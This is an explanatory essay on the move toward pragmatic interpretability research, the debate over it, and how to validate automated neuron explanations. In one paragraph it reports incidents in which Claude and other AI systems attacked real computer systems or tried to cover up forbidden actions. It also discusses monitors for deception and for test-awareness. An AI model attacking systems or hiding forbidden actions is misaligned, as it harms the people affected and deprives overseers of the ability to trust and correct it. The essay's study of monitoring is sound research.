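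*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability research was probably dead.

Anthropic's team described a similar shift a year later. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output.

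The loss of readable reasoning was one motive. Another was a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know why the systems had done this, and often could not tell from the outputs alone. Anthropic still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but no longer only by breaking them down into components.

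Some researchers think the field is giving up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources and now have to compete on practical tasks with methods that need far fewer and never look inside the model. The research that succeeds may improve a score without improving anyone's understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by forecasting its applications.

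Cammarata gives a more specific reason to study the whole network. He argues that "deception" may be a reasonable starting point for a search, but that the parts that produce deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that researchers won't know about until they look.

The pragmatic approach tracks reorganisation best when a developer already knows which behaviour to worry about. A proxy task for deception can show whether a monitor still works after an update, but it won't reveal a new mechanism that the task doesn't trigger. A fuller map of the network might reveal it, if researchers could produce one for every version they wanted to compare.

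### Explanations written by machines

People could not produce such maps by hand. At one minute per neuron, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to label GPT-2 XL, and the labels would describe only one checkpoint. Cammarata therefore expects AI agents to run many of the experiments.

Other systems describe activations in words. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's research posts, lists a December 2025 example, Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that people can't trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that such systems may invent the thoughts a monitor is supposed to find.

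A plain-language explanation of a network makes it legible only to the extent that people can test the explanation. A sentence such as "the model is considering whether this is a test" is easy to understand, but if it is wrong, the observer has learned nothing about the network.

One way to check an explanation of a neuron is to use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The scoring has to account for how rarely most neurons are active. If a neuron is active on one token in 1,000, always predicting that it is inactive will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. A fair test should include plenty of cases where the neuron is active, along with similar text where it should be inactive.

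As with probes, an automated interpreter's accurate predictions still need support from an intervention. If the interpreter reports that a model is considering whether it is in a test, suppressing the relevant activation should make the model behave more as it does when nothing suggests a test.

Researchers also need controls for the interpreter itself. They can try it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so a convincing account of learned concepts would suggest the interpreter is unreliable. They can also try it on models whose training they know, as Minder and colleagues did when they tested whether an AI agent could work out what a model had been fine-tuned on.

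People can then check a random sample of the labels. If they find no mistakes in 300 labels, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all the labels are wrong. In GPT-2 XL, up to about 3,000 labels could still be wrong. A random sample could easily miss a rare neuron that matters for safety, so anyone relying on a particular label should test it individually.
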